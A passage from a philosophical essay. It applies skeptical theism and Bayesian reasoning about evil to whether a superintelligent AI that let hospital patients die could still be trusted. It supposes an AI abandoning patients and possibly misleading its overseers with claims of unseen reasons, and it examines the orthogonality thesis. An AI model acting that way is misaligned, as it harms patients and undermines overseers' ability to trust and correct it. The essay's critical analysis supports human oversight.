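| Some good logically required their deaths | Holds if such a good exists and outweighs the deaths | The same | The same |

The lethal infection is probably the first excuse that would occur to the minister, but it works only if the system could not have treated the patients without spreading the disease. Hospitals already treat people with dangerous infections in isolation rooms, so even the first version of the system would have to show that it had run out of rooms or protective equipment. The second version would have to show that the infection could escape from a sealed room staffed by robots.

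Of the excuses that more power doesn't weaken, the patients' refusal is the easiest to check. Nurses and relatives would probably have known about it, and the system could have reported it in one sentence. The hardest to check is that some good logically required the deaths, and nobody has suggested what that good might be. Anyone who defends the hospital system this way is claiming that not even God could have achieved the good without the deaths, which is a much stronger claim than that the system knew something about infections that we don't.

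The table leaves out the reply that the agent's reasons are too complex for a human to follow, because that reply only asserts that an excuse for the deaths exists, without giving one. For the first version, the excuse might be a long account of shortages and competing emergencies, like one any overworked administrator could give. The third version faces no shortages. If its makers have advertised it to the minister as able to do almost anything, they have also implied that most of the ordinary excuses don't apply to it.

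## How strongly a harmful act counts against its agent

Suppose the health minister accepts that the hospital system may have had a reason for the deaths, one that no human can see. She may still trust the system less, because an act can count against an agent without proving that the agent is bad. We can use Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, to work out how much it should count.

### Bayes' rule

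Call an agent good if it has the kind of goals that make an AI friendly, and bad otherwise, even if it is merely indifferent. The odds that an agent is good are the probability that it is good divided by the probability that it is bad. In its odds form, Bayes' rule is:

P(good | act) / P(bad | act) = [P(good) / P(bad)] × [P(act | good) / P(act | bad)]

The vertical line means "given", so P(good | act) is the probability that the agent is good given that it did the act. The left-hand side is the odds that the agent is good after we learn of the act, and P(good) / P(bad) is the prior odds, from before we learned of it. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a good agent would do the act divided by the probability that a bad one would.

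These numbers are only illustrative. Before the deaths, the minister put the odds that the system was good at 9 to 1, or 90%. She thinks a good system would do something like this with probability 0.01, mainly by mistake, and a bad one with probability 0.2. The likelihood ratio is 0.01 / 0.2 = 0.05, so the odds fall to 9 × 0.05 = 0.45. The probability that the system is good is then 0.45 / (1 + 0.45), or about 31%, so she now thinks it is probably bad.

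Suppose the system's makers then persuade her that good systems quite often have unseen reasons for such acts, and she raises her probability that a good system would act this way from 0.01 to 0.1. The odds that the system is good become 9 × 0.5 = 4.5, a probability of about 82%. The deaths still count against the system, but much less than before.

Because only the ratio matters, a harmful act can be weak evidence against its agent even if good agents rarely do such things, since bad agents may rarely do them too. A system that only wanted to count grains of sand might have almost no reason to abandon a ward, and an agent that chooses what we see would avoid such a conspicuous harm. If the probability that a bad system would abandon the ward were 0.012 instead of 0.2, the minister would still be about 88% confident that the system was good.

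Strong evidence can also leave a conclusion improbable. Wykstra and Perrine, in *Foundations of Skeptical Theism*, adapt an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. If you glimpse that the next card in a pack is red, the chance that it is the jack of hearts doubles from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26, but the card is still probably a different one. Similarly, if the minister had begun with odds of 180 to 1 that the system was good, the same deaths would have lowered those odds only to 9 to 1.

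### Possible reasons and probable reasons

A good agent might let the patients die because it had a justifying reason or because it made a mistake. If mistakes account for a probability of 0.01, the makers can raise the total to 0.1 only by showing that a good system would have such a reason, and act on it, about 9% of the time. If they show only that a reason is possible, its probability might be 1 in 10,000. That would raise the total from 0.01 to 0.0101 and leave the minister's estimate at 31%.

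People who appeal to unseen reasons often overlook how likely it is that a good agent would commit the harmful act. "We can't rule it out" is true whether that probability is 9% or one in a billion. Because a powerful agent can avoid many harms that a weak one can't, the probability should usually fall as the agent's power grows.

### When harmful acts add up

If the system abandons a second ward, and the two acts are independent, we multiply by the likelihood ratio again. At the original rates, the odds fall to 9 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0225, which gives a probability of about 2% that the system is good. At the more generous rates, the odds fall to 2.25, a probability of 69%. After four acts at those rates, the probability is 36%.

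Two acts are "independent" here if, once we know whether the agent is good, learning of one does not change the probability of the other. Acts by the same agent often fail this condition, because one hidden project might explain several of them. Some skeptical theists use a similar point to deny that each new evil adds to the case against God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. The daily sunrise counts against a version in which the Earth always keeps the same face to the Sun, but once we have dropped that version, further sunrises do not count against one in which the Earth also spins. In the same way, unexplained evils might rule out a God who always explains himself, but not a God whose reasons we usually can't see.

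Suppose that one good system in ten has a hidden project that gives it a 0.1 probability of abandoning any particular ward, and that the other nine never abandon one. The average probability for good systems is still 0.01, so the first abandoned ward lowers the minister's confidence that the system is good to 31%, as before. But it also rules out the nine, so if the system is good, the probability that it abandons a second ward is 0.1. If the probability for a bad system is still 0.2, a second abandoned ward lowers her confidence to about 18%, rather than 2%.

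Dependence between an agent's harmful acts can greatly weaken the later acts as evidence, but the first act still counts in full. The later acts stop counting altogether only if the kind of good agent that remains plausible after the first act would do them as often as a bad agent would. A defender can't explain away the evidence just by inventing a good agent of that kind afterward, because if hardly any good agents were of that kind to begin with, the first act was very improbable from a good agent.

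### The harm and our failure to explain it

The minister has learned that the patients died and that nobody can find a good reason for it. To account for both facts, we multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio for the deaths, and then by the likelihood ratio for nobody finding a good reason, given that the deaths happened.

Suppose that if a good system had let the patients die, there would be a 95% chance that we would see no good reason for it, and that if a bad system had done so, we would certainly see none. The second ratio is then 0.95, which lowers the minister's confidence that the system is good only from 31% to 30%. The deaths themselves had already lowered it from 90% to 31%.

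The philosopher Paul Draper makes this distinction in the debate about God in *Confirmation theory and the core of CORNEA* (2014). He grants that if God exists, we should not expect to know God's reasons for some evils. He concludes that our inability to explain those evils is not strong evidence against God, but that the evils themselves may still be. So a skeptical theist who has answered the noseeum inference has dealt with only part of the evidence.

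Our failure to see a reason for a harmful act counts more against the agent when we had a good chance of finding one. If a good system would usually have acted because of an infection that shows up in blood tests, we might miss its reason only 30% of the time. When the tests show no infection, the minister's confidence that the system is good falls from 31% to about 12%.

### CORNEA in terms of probability

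CORNEA, Wykstra's test for when we may infer that something is absent because we don't see it, also has a probabilistic version. Wykstra and Perrine apply this version to "levering evidence", their term for evidence strong enough to move someone reasonably from suspended judgement (a probability of around 0.5) to firm belief (0.99 or more). They hold that evidence E is levering evidence for a hypothesis H only if P(E | not-H) is below 0.5, given our background knowledge. Under CORNEA, a person may claim to have levering evidence only if it is reasonable for her to believe that this condition holds.

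Rowe takes our failure to see any good that justifies the fawn's suffering as evidence that there is none. But if there were such a good, we might well fail to see it more than half the time, and then our failure would not be levering evidence that none exists.

Restating the test this way answers the objection that it rules out reasonable inferences, such as the parent's about nap time. In Wykstra and Perrine's version of an example from the philosopher Justin McBrayer, Holt owns the only ticket in a church raffle and one ticket in a million-ticket raffle. His brother steals one of them, and Holt doesn't know which, so he has about an even chance of holding a winner. The brother, who always confesses honestly, then admits that he took the church ticket. Holt should now be almost certain that his remaining ticket will lose. But his brother would have confessed the same thing even if that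 ticket were going to win, so the confession seems to fail the test.

It passes once we ask about probabilities. If we know only that Holt holds a winning ticket, it is almost certainly the church ticket, and in that case his brother would have confessed to taking the other one. The probability of the confession his brother actually made, given that Holt holds a winning ticket, is about one in a million.

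The limit of 0.5 is very lenient. Moving from even odds to 99 to 1 takes a likelihood ratio of at least 99. Since P(E | H) can't exceed 1, P(E | not-H) must be about 0.01 or less. But evidence that fails the test may still weakly support H. If we would always fail to see a reason when there was none, and would fail to see one 60% of the time when there was one, then seeing no reason should raise our confidence that there is none from 50% to 62.5%. Wykstra once claimed that Rowe's evidence was not even weak evidence for atheism, but later accepted that this went too far.

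We also have to describe the evidence correctly. In 1996 Rowe offered a Bayesian argument from the premise that no good we know of justifies God in permitting certain evils. He counted this premise as true if God does not exist, since a nonexistent God isn't justified in permitting anything. The premise therefore has probability 1 given atheism, and it counts against God's existence if its probability given God is any lower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same reasoning works for "Either God does not exist or there is a pen in my pocket". Someone who believes this only because he found a pen has learned nothing about God, and he should reason from his total evidence, which is that there is a pen. The minister should likewise consider everything she knows about the ward, including the system's refusal to explain, and not just that "something bad happened".

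### Draper's indifferent universe

In 1989 Draper based an argument from evil on the facts about pain and pleasure rather than on our failure to explain them. He was following David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that a world that mixes good and bad as ours does most probably had a cause that was neither good nor malicious.

Draper compares theism with the hypothesis of indifference, according to which the nature and condition of sentient beings on Earth do not result from benevolent or malevolent actions by any nonhuman person. He then considers what we know about pain and pleasure. Much of it is biologically useful, both to moral agents such as adult humans and to other animals, and some of it has no known use. Call all these facts O. Draper argues that

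- the hypothesis of indifference is at least as probable as theism before we consider O, and
- O is more probable if indifference is true than if theism is true.

If both premises are true and the hypotheses are incompatible, Bayes' rule implies that theism is more likely false than true.

Draper supports the claim about O by considering what pain and pleasure do. In an indifferent universe, we would expect them to play a biological role, steering animals towards food and away from fire. If a good God existed, we would also expect them to play a moral role, with cruel people suffering more than kind ones, for example. Since their role is mostly biological, he thinks O fits indifference better.

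In *Skeptical Theism, Abductive Atheology, and Theory Versioning*, Perrine and Wykstra acknowledge that the reply to Rowe may not be enough against arguments like Draper's. One reply to Draper is that, for all we know, a pattern of pain like ours is necessary for some great good that involves higher animals. But suppose O has a probability of 0.4 in an indifferent universe, and God would allow O only if it were necessary in this way. Then theism fits O as well as indifference does only if the probability that O is necessary, given that God exists, is at least 0.4. If we have no idea what that probability is, we can say neither that Draper is right nor that theism fits O equally well.

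Critics also dispute how probable the two hypotheses were to begin with. The hypothesis of indifference is a sweeping claim about every nonhuman person, and it might be compatible with a God who started the universe and then left it alone. Draper can avoid both problems by using another rival to theism that he mentions, an all-powerful and all-knowing creator to whom no one's pain or pleasure matters in itself. But even if his argument succeeds, it doesn't show how far below one half the probability of theism is, and other evidence might raise it again. For example, some people have experiences that seem to be of a loving God, and these might be more likely if such a God exists.

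In the hospital case, a malicious system would probably have harmed many more patients. An indifferent system, which cared only about some other goal, might treat patients well when this served that goal and abandon them when it didn't. Indifference would therefore fit both the good years and what happened on the ward.

### Tooley's argument from unknown reasons

The American philosopher Michael Tooley points out that there may also be unseen reasons against what the agent did, although people who appeal to unseen reasons usually imagine ones in its favour. For example, the system might have known that the patients could have saved thousands of other lives, which would make their deaths even worse than we think.

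In his 2008 debate with Plantinga, Tooley discusses the Lisbon earthquake of 1755, which killed about 60,000 people. Judged only by the considerations we know of, allowing it would be wrong. Tooley argues that, before we have any evidence about them, unknown considerations are as likely to count against an act as for it. If there is one possible unknown consideration on each side, equal in weight and as likely to be present as absent, there are four equally likely cases. Only the case where the favourable one is present alone could make it right to allow the earthquake, and even then it might not be weighty enough. So allowing the earthquake is still probably wrong.

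Tooley extends this to many events. According to Langtry, in *Rightmaking and Wrongmaking Properties, Evil, and Theism*, Tooley argued in 2008 that the probability that God exists is "less than 1/(n + 1)", where n is the number of evils that, judged by what we know, it would be wrong to allow. God exists only if it was permissible to allow all of them. In *Calum Miller’s attempted refutation of Michael Tooley’s evidential argument from evil* (2022), Tooley says more loosely that the probability that it was not wrong to allow any of the n evils is "of the order of 1/(N + 1)".

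The simplest case of the bound assumes that unknown considerations either excuse an apparently wrong permission or don't. Among n such permissions, the number excused could be anything from 0 to n, which gives n + 1 possibilities. Tooley uses a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap that treats these totals as equally likely. Every permission is excused in only one of them, so the probability that all are excused is 1/(n + 1). This is 1 in 10 for nine apparently wrong permissions and about one in a billion for a billion. The probability is lower still if some favourable considerations are too weak to excuse the permissions they favour.

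If we treat each of ten apparently wrong permissions as a separate coin toss, the chance that God is excused for all of them is 1 in 1,024. Tooley's method is more favorable to God, giving a chance of 1 in 11. Under Carnap's method, if we found that many such permissions were excused, we would expect the next one to be excused too.

The assumption that unknown considerations are symmetrical is the most doubtful part of the argument. If God exists, he allowed each of these evils for a good reason, so we would expect the hidden considerations to be mostly in his favour. *What the argument from evil should, but cannot, be* (2018) argues that Tooley begs the question against the theist, and compares this with ignoring a base rate, as when a doctor reads a test result without asking how common the disease is. Suppose we assign a 10% probability to a God who has a good reason for every evil he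 permits, and use Tooley's method for the other 90%. The probability that every permission is excused then never falls below 10%, however many evils we count. Tooley can ask what justifies the 10%, but his method doesn't show that it should be close to zero.

Miller (2019) similarly objects in *What's wrong with Tooley's argument from evil?* that an evil's occurrence can itself be evidence that God was right to allow it. Tooley replies that this works only if we have some other evidence for God. For example, I probably wouldn't infer that a stranger had a good reason for breaking my window, but I might infer it about a friend.

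Langtry adds that some circumstances cancel a reason without outweighing it. He imagines an event that would painlessly kill all 51,000 living humans one microsecond before another event would have killed them anyway. A bystander who could prevent only the earlier event does nothing wrong by letting it happen, even though there is no reason to let it happen. We call an act apparently wrong when the reasons we know of are mostly against it, so a hidden fact that cancels those reasons can only help the agent. The unknowns may therefore not be as evenly balanced as Tooley supposes.

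Tooley has also accepted, in response to Miller, that his argument must cover good states of affairs as well as evils, and he believes he can repair it. Even if he can, the repaired argument would prove less about an AI than about God, because a good AI can make mistakes.

### Grounds for trusting God

The result depends heavily on the prior odds, which theists may support by appealing to philosophical arguments, religious experience or revelation. Some think belief in God can be reasonable without any argument. Tooley says that his conclusion holds only if belief in God has no such support.

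The support must be for God's goodness, though, not just his power. Suppose someone proves that the universe had an all-powerful creator. This makes a good creator more probable, but it makes an indifferent or malicious one more probable in the same proportion, so the odds between them don't change. Tooley observes in his encyclopedia article that a perfectly good all-powerful being seems, on the face of it, no more likely to exist than a perfectly evil or indifferent one. The ontological argument is meant to prove that a perfect being must exist. Because perfection includes goodness, the argument would settle the matter if it were sound, but few philosophers think it is.

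### Does intelligence bring goodness?

For an AI, the prior depends partly on how people made it, including what goals they tried to give it and how well their methods have worked before. It also depends on whether a sufficiently intelligent agent tends to become good whatever its makers do.

The best argument for Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that skill at prediction and planning is just as useful for one goal as for another. A planner predicts what would follow from each available action and chooses the one that best serves its goal, whatever that goal is. A chemist's knowledge helps her equally well to cure people or to poison them. An intelligent agent also has a reason to keep its present goal, because it would probably stop pursuing that goal if it adopted a different one. So we shouldn't expect an AI whose goal is to make paperclips to abandon that goal merely because it becomes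 more intelligent.

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, replies with an argument that relies mostly on claims Bostrom accepts.

1. Nobody can program a complex goal in full detail. Even "make paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips too small to hold any paper.
2. A superintelligence with a complex goal must therefore learn what the goal is.
3. It can't learn a final goal by checking it against some further goal, because the further goal would then be the final one. It can instead look for the version that fits best with its other goals and beliefs, so that its standard is coherence.
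4. A coherent agent's plans must fit with those of its future selves.
5. Software can be copied, split and rewritten, so there is no sharp line between a program's future selves and its descendants, or between its own goals and those of the people who made it. Nor is there a sharp line between its makers and everyone else.
6. An agent that looks for coherence among everyone's goals is reasoning ethically, or nearly so.

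Petersen supports the claim about future selves with Derek Parfit's imaginary man who doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday, though he minds it as much as anyone when Tuesday comes. The philosopher Sharon Street describes how such a person, whom she calls Hortense, would have to live. Hortense books a painful operation for Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows she will try to cancel it, so she hires thugs to drag her there. Petersen thinks a person who works against herself like this is incoherent, even if she is very good at planning.

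The early steps are plausible, and they show that it is hasty to call intelligence only a tool if an agent must use it to work out what it wants. But the step from copies to other people is much weaker. Even if no sharp line separates the two, they can still be very different. A copy of the paperclip-maker shares its goals, while a stranger does not. Learning where a goal came from also doesn't oblige an agent to serve whoever produced it. A woman may know that her parents raised her to take over the family shop and still coherently decide to become a pilot.

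Petersen admits two further problems. The philosopher Allan Gibbard has argued that there could be a perfectly coherent Caligula, who wants to cause as much suffering as possible. A superintelligence might also have a goal simple enough to specify in advance, such as making as many objects as possible of an exact shape, size and alloy, and would then have nothing to learn. Petersen estimates about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical.

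Suppose Petersen's 30% is right, and that otherwise the system is good only if its makers succeeded. If they had an even chance of success, the prior probability that the system is good is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%. Someone who thinks intelligence does nothing to make an agent good would say 50%. With the original likelihood ratio of 0.05, the deaths lower these to about 8% and 5%. Even someone who accepts Petersen's estimate could start from the minister's 90% only if the makers had about an 86% chance of success. So the dispute about intelligence matters less here than how reliably people can build a good system.

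### What the unseen-reasons reply needs

Unseen reasons stop a harmful act from counting against an agent only if they make the act at least as probable from a good agent as from a bad one. If they make it less probable than that, they can still reduce how much it counts. Suppose the minister starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the system is good, and a bad system would do such a thing with a probability of 0.2. She will still think the system more likely good than bad if a good one would do it with a probability above about 0.022. But she will probably want to be much more than 50% sure that the system is good before she leaves it in charge of every hospital in the country.

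The makers therefore need some evidence that good systems face situations that justify abandoning a ward, and often enough. This could come from earlier cases in which a similar system did something that looked terrible and investigators later confirmed its reason. The makers also need evidence for the prior that doesn't already assume there was a good reason for these deaths. Strong evidence of one kind can make up for some weakness in the other, but a mere possibility adds almost nothing to either.

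The makers may answer that nobody can estimate how often a superior agent has reasons beyond our understanding. Perhaps the minister can say only that the probability of a good system doing this is between 0.001 and 0.2. If she was 90% confident beforehand that the system was good, her confidence should now be between 4% and 90%. If the makers want her to act as though it were 90%, they have to give her a reason for choosing that end of the range.

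## What suspending judgement would cost

The minister might decide that nobody can say how likely a good system was to abandon the ward, and so form no opinion about it. But she still has to run the hospitals, and the same doubt may extend to judgements she needs to make. Critics of skeptical theism argue that people who take unseen reasons seriously enough can no longer say whether to help someone in danger.

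### The child in the woods

Danaher imagines that you are walking in the woods and find a small child tied to a tree, bleeding heavily and close to death. Nearly everyone would say that you should untie the child and call an ambulance. But suppose you are a skeptical theist. You believe that if the child dies, God will have had a good reason for permitting it, though you don't expect to see what it is. You may then prevent some great good by intervening, or allow a terrible evil for nothing by walking on. Danaher quotes the philosopher Scott Sehon, who argued in 2010 that a theist in this position "should be the victim of moral paralysis". Sehon means that a view which makes the rescue doubtful must contain a mistake.

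In *Sceptical Theism and Evidential Arguments from Evil*, Almeida and Oppy (2003) explain where the doubt enters our ordinary reasoning about such cases. They set out that reasoning roughly as follows.

1. I have a reason to prevent this harm.
2. I have found no reason against preventing it.
3. So there is no reason against preventing it.
4. So, all things considered, I should prevent it.

The step from 2 to 3 is a noseeum inference, like Rowe's. Bergmann's principles about unknown goods, which are meant to block Rowe's inference, rest on the limits of our minds and the complexity of the world. Those limits affect our knowledge of our own reasons as much as our knowledge of God's. If they make it "not unlikely" that some unknown good would justify God in letting the child die, they seem to make it not unlikely that some unknown good would justify you in doing the same.

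We make inferences of this kind all the time. Almeida and Oppy point out that eating Weetbix for breakfast could conceivably decide the next election, through a chain of events that a better-informed creature would find obvious. We ignore this possibility because we think it is extremely improbable. Someone who refused to assign it any probability could not ignore it, and would have no basis for choosing one breakfast over another.

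In *Reply to Bergmann and Rea*, Almeida and Oppy apply this to rescuing a child. Suppose letting the child die would be justified if it prevented the destruction of the world. If you are almost certain that it wouldn't, you should save the child, and if you are almost certain that it would, you should not. But if you say the probability that it would could be anything from 0 to 1, you have no more reason to save the child than to walk on.

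### Acting on the reasons we have

Bergmann and the philosopher Michael Rea replied in 2005 that you don't need the noseeum inference to know that you should help. You have a strong reason to save the child, you have found no reason to let the child die, and you are unlikely to find one in the time available. They think this is enough to show that you ought to act. They add that the child might, for all you know, grow up to cause the deaths of millions. The rescue would then be a disaster, but it might still be what you ought to have done.

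Almeida and Oppy agree that we can have a duty that turns out to have terrible results. But they think you can't reasonably believe you have a duty unless you're willing to say that terrible results are unlikely. Maitzen, in *The Moral Skepticism Objection to Skeptical Theism*, supports them with a story about a tribesman who walks into a field hospital in the jungle and sees a stranger about to cut open his unconscious wife. The stranger is a surgeon removing her appendix. The tribesman has heard that oddly dressed magicians save dying people by cutting them open, and he knows that he couldn't tell such a rescue from a murder. Maitzen thinks he is permitted to attack the surgeon but has no duty to, because he has good reason to doubt his own judgement. If skeptical theists have as much reason to doubt their judgement about value as the tribesman has to doubt his about medicine, they are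 permitted to save the child but can't say that they have a duty to.

The story is persuasive partly because the tribesman has some evidence that such cures happen. You have no similar evidence that letting bleeding children die in the woods does any good. If you had often heard of such deaths preventing epidemics, you might well hesitate to cut the ropes, but you should cut them if you merely can't rule out some benefit.

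A skeptical theist can therefore escape paralysis by claiming only that hidden goods are possible. But a mere possibility hardly helped the makers of the hospital system, and it will not help the skeptical theist much more against Rowe. *Skeptical theism, moral skepticism, and epistemic propriety* (2017) argues that skeptical theists switch between two interpretations of their view, and that once they stop, they have to choose between moral skepticism and failing to answer the argument from evil. The best way to avoid that choice would be to show that God is much more likely than we are to have a hidden reason for letting a child suffer.

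### Lenman on cluelessness

Daniel Howard-Snyder answers the charge of paralysis by pointing out that nobody knows the distant consequences of their actions, whether or not they believe in God. The British philosopher James Lenman described this ignorance in his 2000 article *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*. The article criticises consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences, including those in the remote future.

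Some acts affect which people will exist. If you save a child, she may have children and grandchildren, and each of them will change whom other people meet and marry. Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Hitler. Such effects may spread for as long as there are people, so the consequences we can foresee are probably a tiny part of the total. If whether an act is right depends on all its consequences, we have almost no idea which of our acts are right.

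Consequentialists often reply that unforeseen benefits and harms are equally likely, so we can ignore both, much as Tooley treats unknown moral considerations as evenly balanced. Lenman doubts that complete ignorance entitles us to call them equally likely. He also thinks that even if they were, the consequences we can foresee would give us only a very weak reason to act. He compares our position to choosing between plans for the D-Day landings when all we know is that one of them will lead to a dog breaking its leg. The dog's injury matters, but it is hardly good grounds for choosing a plan.

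Howard-Snyder uses this kind of ignorance to pose a dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. On some moral theories, including consequentialism, our duties depend on facts we often can't discover. People who accept those theories should already doubt what their duties are, so skeptical theism isn't the cause. On other theories, our duties depend on facts we usually can discover, so unknown goods give us no reason to doubt what we ought to do. In *Agnosticism, the Moral Skepticism Objection, and Commonsense Morality*, Howard-Snyder discusses only the skeptical half of skeptical theism, which he calls Agnosticism.

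This helps people who don't judge acts by results alone if they think that what you owe the child depends on what you can know: that she is dying, that you can save her, and that you have no sign of any reason not to. They can admit complete ignorance of the next thousand years and still untie her. This helps them much less if they think, as many who reject consequentialism do, that a duty to rescue gives way whenever enough is in fact at stake on the other side. They then still need to believe that so much is unlikely to be at stake. Almeida and Oppy add that the hidden considerations need not be consequences. For example, you might have a right to stand aside without knowing it.

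A theist's position also differs from ordinary ignorance. Lenman's bandit has no reason to think that the distant future favours killing the woman. A theist, however, believes that every horror that actually happens has a justification. Maitzen argues that she must also accept that if a horror *were* to happen because she allowed it, God would have a sufficient reason for allowing it. If she thinks about this at the tree, she has a reason to hesitate that the bandit lacks.

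### What God may permit and what we must do

The theist can reply that God's reason for permitting a harm need not be a reason for you to permit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mother who could prevent her son's bad mark by forcing him to do his homework. She lets him decide, because having the choice may teach him responsibility. The bad mark itself does nobody any good, and her reason for allowing it is not a reason for him to do badly. Similarly, God may leave the child's rescue up to you because it is good that people are responsible for each other, and you would then have every reason to untie her.

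The problem would disappear if all of God's reasons were like this, but then they would not be unseen, because this reason is part of Swinburne's theodicy. A skeptical theist can't be sure that God's unseen reasons don't affect her own. Almeida and Oppy make a similar reply to the suggestion that God, as our creator, has rights over us that we don't have over each other. We know of that difference, but we can't infer from it whether *unknown* goods depend on our not intervening.

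*A Geachian Cure for Morally Paralyzed Skeptical Theists* (Tomaszewski, 2017) draws on the English philosopher Peter Geach's argument that what "good" requires depends on the noun it goes with. A good knife has to be sharp, for example, but a good pillow doesn't. If "good God" and "good human being" differ in the same way, we could know what a good person does in the woods without knowing what a good God does. This removes the moral paralysis, but it makes Mill's question hard to avoid, since we would need to know what we are praising when we call God good.

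I̶t̶ seems better to say that God and the walker are subject to the same standard and have different information.

A signalman who knows that the bridge ahead has collapsed should stop the train, but a passenger who doesn't know would be wrong to pull the emergency cord. Similarly, God might be right to permit something that you would be wrong to permit. This argument works only if you think the hidden facts are unlikely to favour not intervening, so you can't give up on probabilities altogether.

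### The nurse with the key

Suppose a nurse had noticed in time that the hospital system was withholding treatment, and she had a key to the drug cupboard. Should she have treated the patients if the system may have had an unseen reason for letting them die?

The nurse's doubt covers much less than the theist's. Danaher observes that belief in God affects nearly everything else a person believes about reality, while belief in a superintelligence mainly affects how we deal with AI. The system did not make the world, so if the nurse finds a child tied to a tree on her way home, she has no reason to think the system wanted the child there.

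The nurse's problem may be harder than the theist's, though. An omnipotent God can stop any rescue that would ruin his plans, but a nurse could ruin the plans of a system with limited power. The system also took treatment away, whereas God may only have left the rescue to us. If she already had strong evidence that the system was friendly and had been right in similar cases, she would have a serious reason to hesitate, but without that evidence she should open the cupboard.

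### Street on everything happening for a reason

Sharon Street argues in *If Everything Happens for a Reason* (2014) that the trouble lies in theism itself, however theists reply to Rowe. Her argument has three premises.

1. If theism is true, everything happens for a reason.
2. If everything happens for a reason, we are hopeless judges of what reasons there are.
3. We are not hopeless judges of what reasons there are.

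It follows that theism is false. Street means by "reason" a good moral reason for permitting what happens, and her main example is a real car crash. In July 2005 a drunk driver going the wrong way on a Long Island highway hit a limousine that was taking a family home from a wedding. The crash killed the limousine driver and a seven-year-old flower girl. Street imagines a stranger who could have prevented it by flipping a switch to hold the limousine at a red light for a few more seconds. If nothing else were at stake, we would think him depraved for not flipping it. But if a morally perfect God knew about the crash and could have prevented it, there was a good reason to let it happen.

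Street grants that there could be such a reason, for example if the crash prevented a thousand others like it. She objects to what we would have to accept in order to believe that there was one. She compares the theist to someone who sees the man across the street watch impassively while his child drowns in the family pool. We could keep our belief that he is a good man by deciding that good men sometimes do this. Hardly anyone would, because we are much surer that good men save their drowning children. Street thinks we should likewise treat God's goodness as a moral claim that we can reject because of what it implies.

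The second premise is the one to question. The stranger may be right that the girl's life is a reason to flip the switch, even if he is wrong about everything that weighs against it. Not knowing all the reasons doesn't make him hopeless at recognising any of them. But theists can't take much comfort from this, because they believe that every unexplained horror in history had a sufficient reason that we didn't see. Someone who had missed the decisive consideration that often would have little ground for confidence about the next case.

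Theists may answer that these were God's reasons and not ours. Street distinguishes agent-neutral reasons, which are reasons for anyone, from agent-relative reasons, which belong to a particular agent, as a promise gives a reason to the person who made it. If God allowed the crash to prevent something worse, that seems to be a reason for anyone, including the stranger at the switch. But if he allowed it because of some right that only a creator has, the stranger's reasons may be unaffected. So the theist can protect our moral knowledge by claiming that God's reasons are mostly agent-relative, but she then has to know something about reasons she said were beyond us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that skeptical theists have not developed this reply at much length.

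Street's argument loses most of its force when applied to a superintelligence. Someone can think the hospital system is good without thinking it had a good reason for everything it did, because good systems make mistakes. She also doesn't have to think that anyone had a good reason to permit a crash on the other side of the country. The argument would regain some force if the system also ran the roads and the police and could prevent almost any death it chose to. People who think the system is good would then have to attribute nearly every fatal accident to a good reason or a mistake.

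### Divine lies

Bergmann and Rea also say that theists can know they should rescue people because God has commanded it. But the American philosopher Erik Wielenberg argued in 2010 that skeptical theists have no right to rely on what God tells them. Suppose God has revealed that there is an eternal life of happiness with him. We can't see a good reason for him to lie about this, but skeptical theists can't infer that he probably has none. Many believers accept claims about the afterlife only because they think God has revealed them, and have no other way to check them.

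Descartes thought that God could not be a deceiver because all deception comes from some defect. Maitzen replies that the defect may be in the situation rather than in the deceiver, as when you lie to a murderer about where his intended victim is hiding.

God's commands are open to the same doubt. Almeida and Oppy argue that if God could have unseen reasons for permitting the murder of a child, he could also have unseen reasons for commanding us to do something that we have stronger reasons not to do. Believers also have to decide which commands are really his, and one natural method is to ask what God would have reason to command. Someone might then reject the biblical rule against cooking a goat in its mother's milk because they can see no reason for it, but that is another noseeum inference.

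A believer might say that lying is always wrong, whatever good it would do. This would fully protect revelation from the suspicion that God is lying, but most people think it is right to lie to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. And if we can know that no unseen reason would justify God in lying, Rowe can ask why we can't also know that no unseen reason would justify God in letting a child be tortured.

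The best reply is that we can learn from what someone tells us without first ruling out that he is lying. You can learn the way to the station from a stranger, for example, without proving that he is honest. Perhaps believers can trust God by default in the same way. But default trust is fragile. If your pharmacist told you that she sometimes lies to customers for their own good, and that you could never guess when or how often, you would probably stop taking her word for what was in the bottle. To keep their trust, believers need to think that God is unlikely to deceive them about important things. That may be reasonable, but it is a prediction about what a good God would do, and someone who makes it can't also dismiss Rowe's prediction that God would comfort those who suffer on the ground that God's conduct is unpredictable.

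Nearly all of this applies to the hospital system. If the minister asks whether it had a good reason for the deaths and it says yes, she has only its word. But if it may have had unseen reasons for the deaths, it may also have unseen reasons for misleading her. Even a friendly system might do so to prevent a panic, for instance. So the more its makers excuse its actions by appealing to reasons they can't see, the less they can trust what it says.

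Default trust is also harder to defend here, because the deaths have already given the minister a reason to be suspicious. Unlike a believer, though, she can compare what the system tells her with its records, ask it questions whose answers she already knows, and get other people to test its claims about infections. These checks are least useful for the claim she most wants to rely on, that the system had a good reason she can't understand.

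### Which doubts we can live with

The minister can suspend judgement about the act indefinitely. She may never find out whether the deaths prevented something worse, and she can say so while still treating the next patients and ordering an inquiry. Jurors do something similar when they acquit a man without deciding that he is innocent. Her doubt is stable as long as it doesn't spread to her other estimates. She has to keep believing that abandoning the next ward would probably be a disaster, or she will have no reason to prevent it.

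It is harder for the minister to suspend judgement about the agent, because she can't also postpone deciding who runs the hospitals. If she leaves the system in charge while she makes up her mind, she is acting as if she trusts it. She could instead put doctors back in charge and keep an open mind about the system's goals, which would make sense if the doctors can do the job nearly as well. She also has to stay open to evidence. Almeida and Oppy ask us to imagine finding a billion inhabited planets in our galaxy, whose trillions of inhabitants live in unrelieved misery, and then finding the same in millions of other galaxies. If suffering could never count against God, even this discovery would not, which they find absurd. It would be no less absurd for the minister to say that no number of abandoned wards could lower her opinion of the system. Maitzen adds that people who are too ignorant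 of value to doubt God because of suffering are also too ignorant to credit him with sudden recoveries. By the same reasoning, the system's makers would have to stop citing its good years in its favour.

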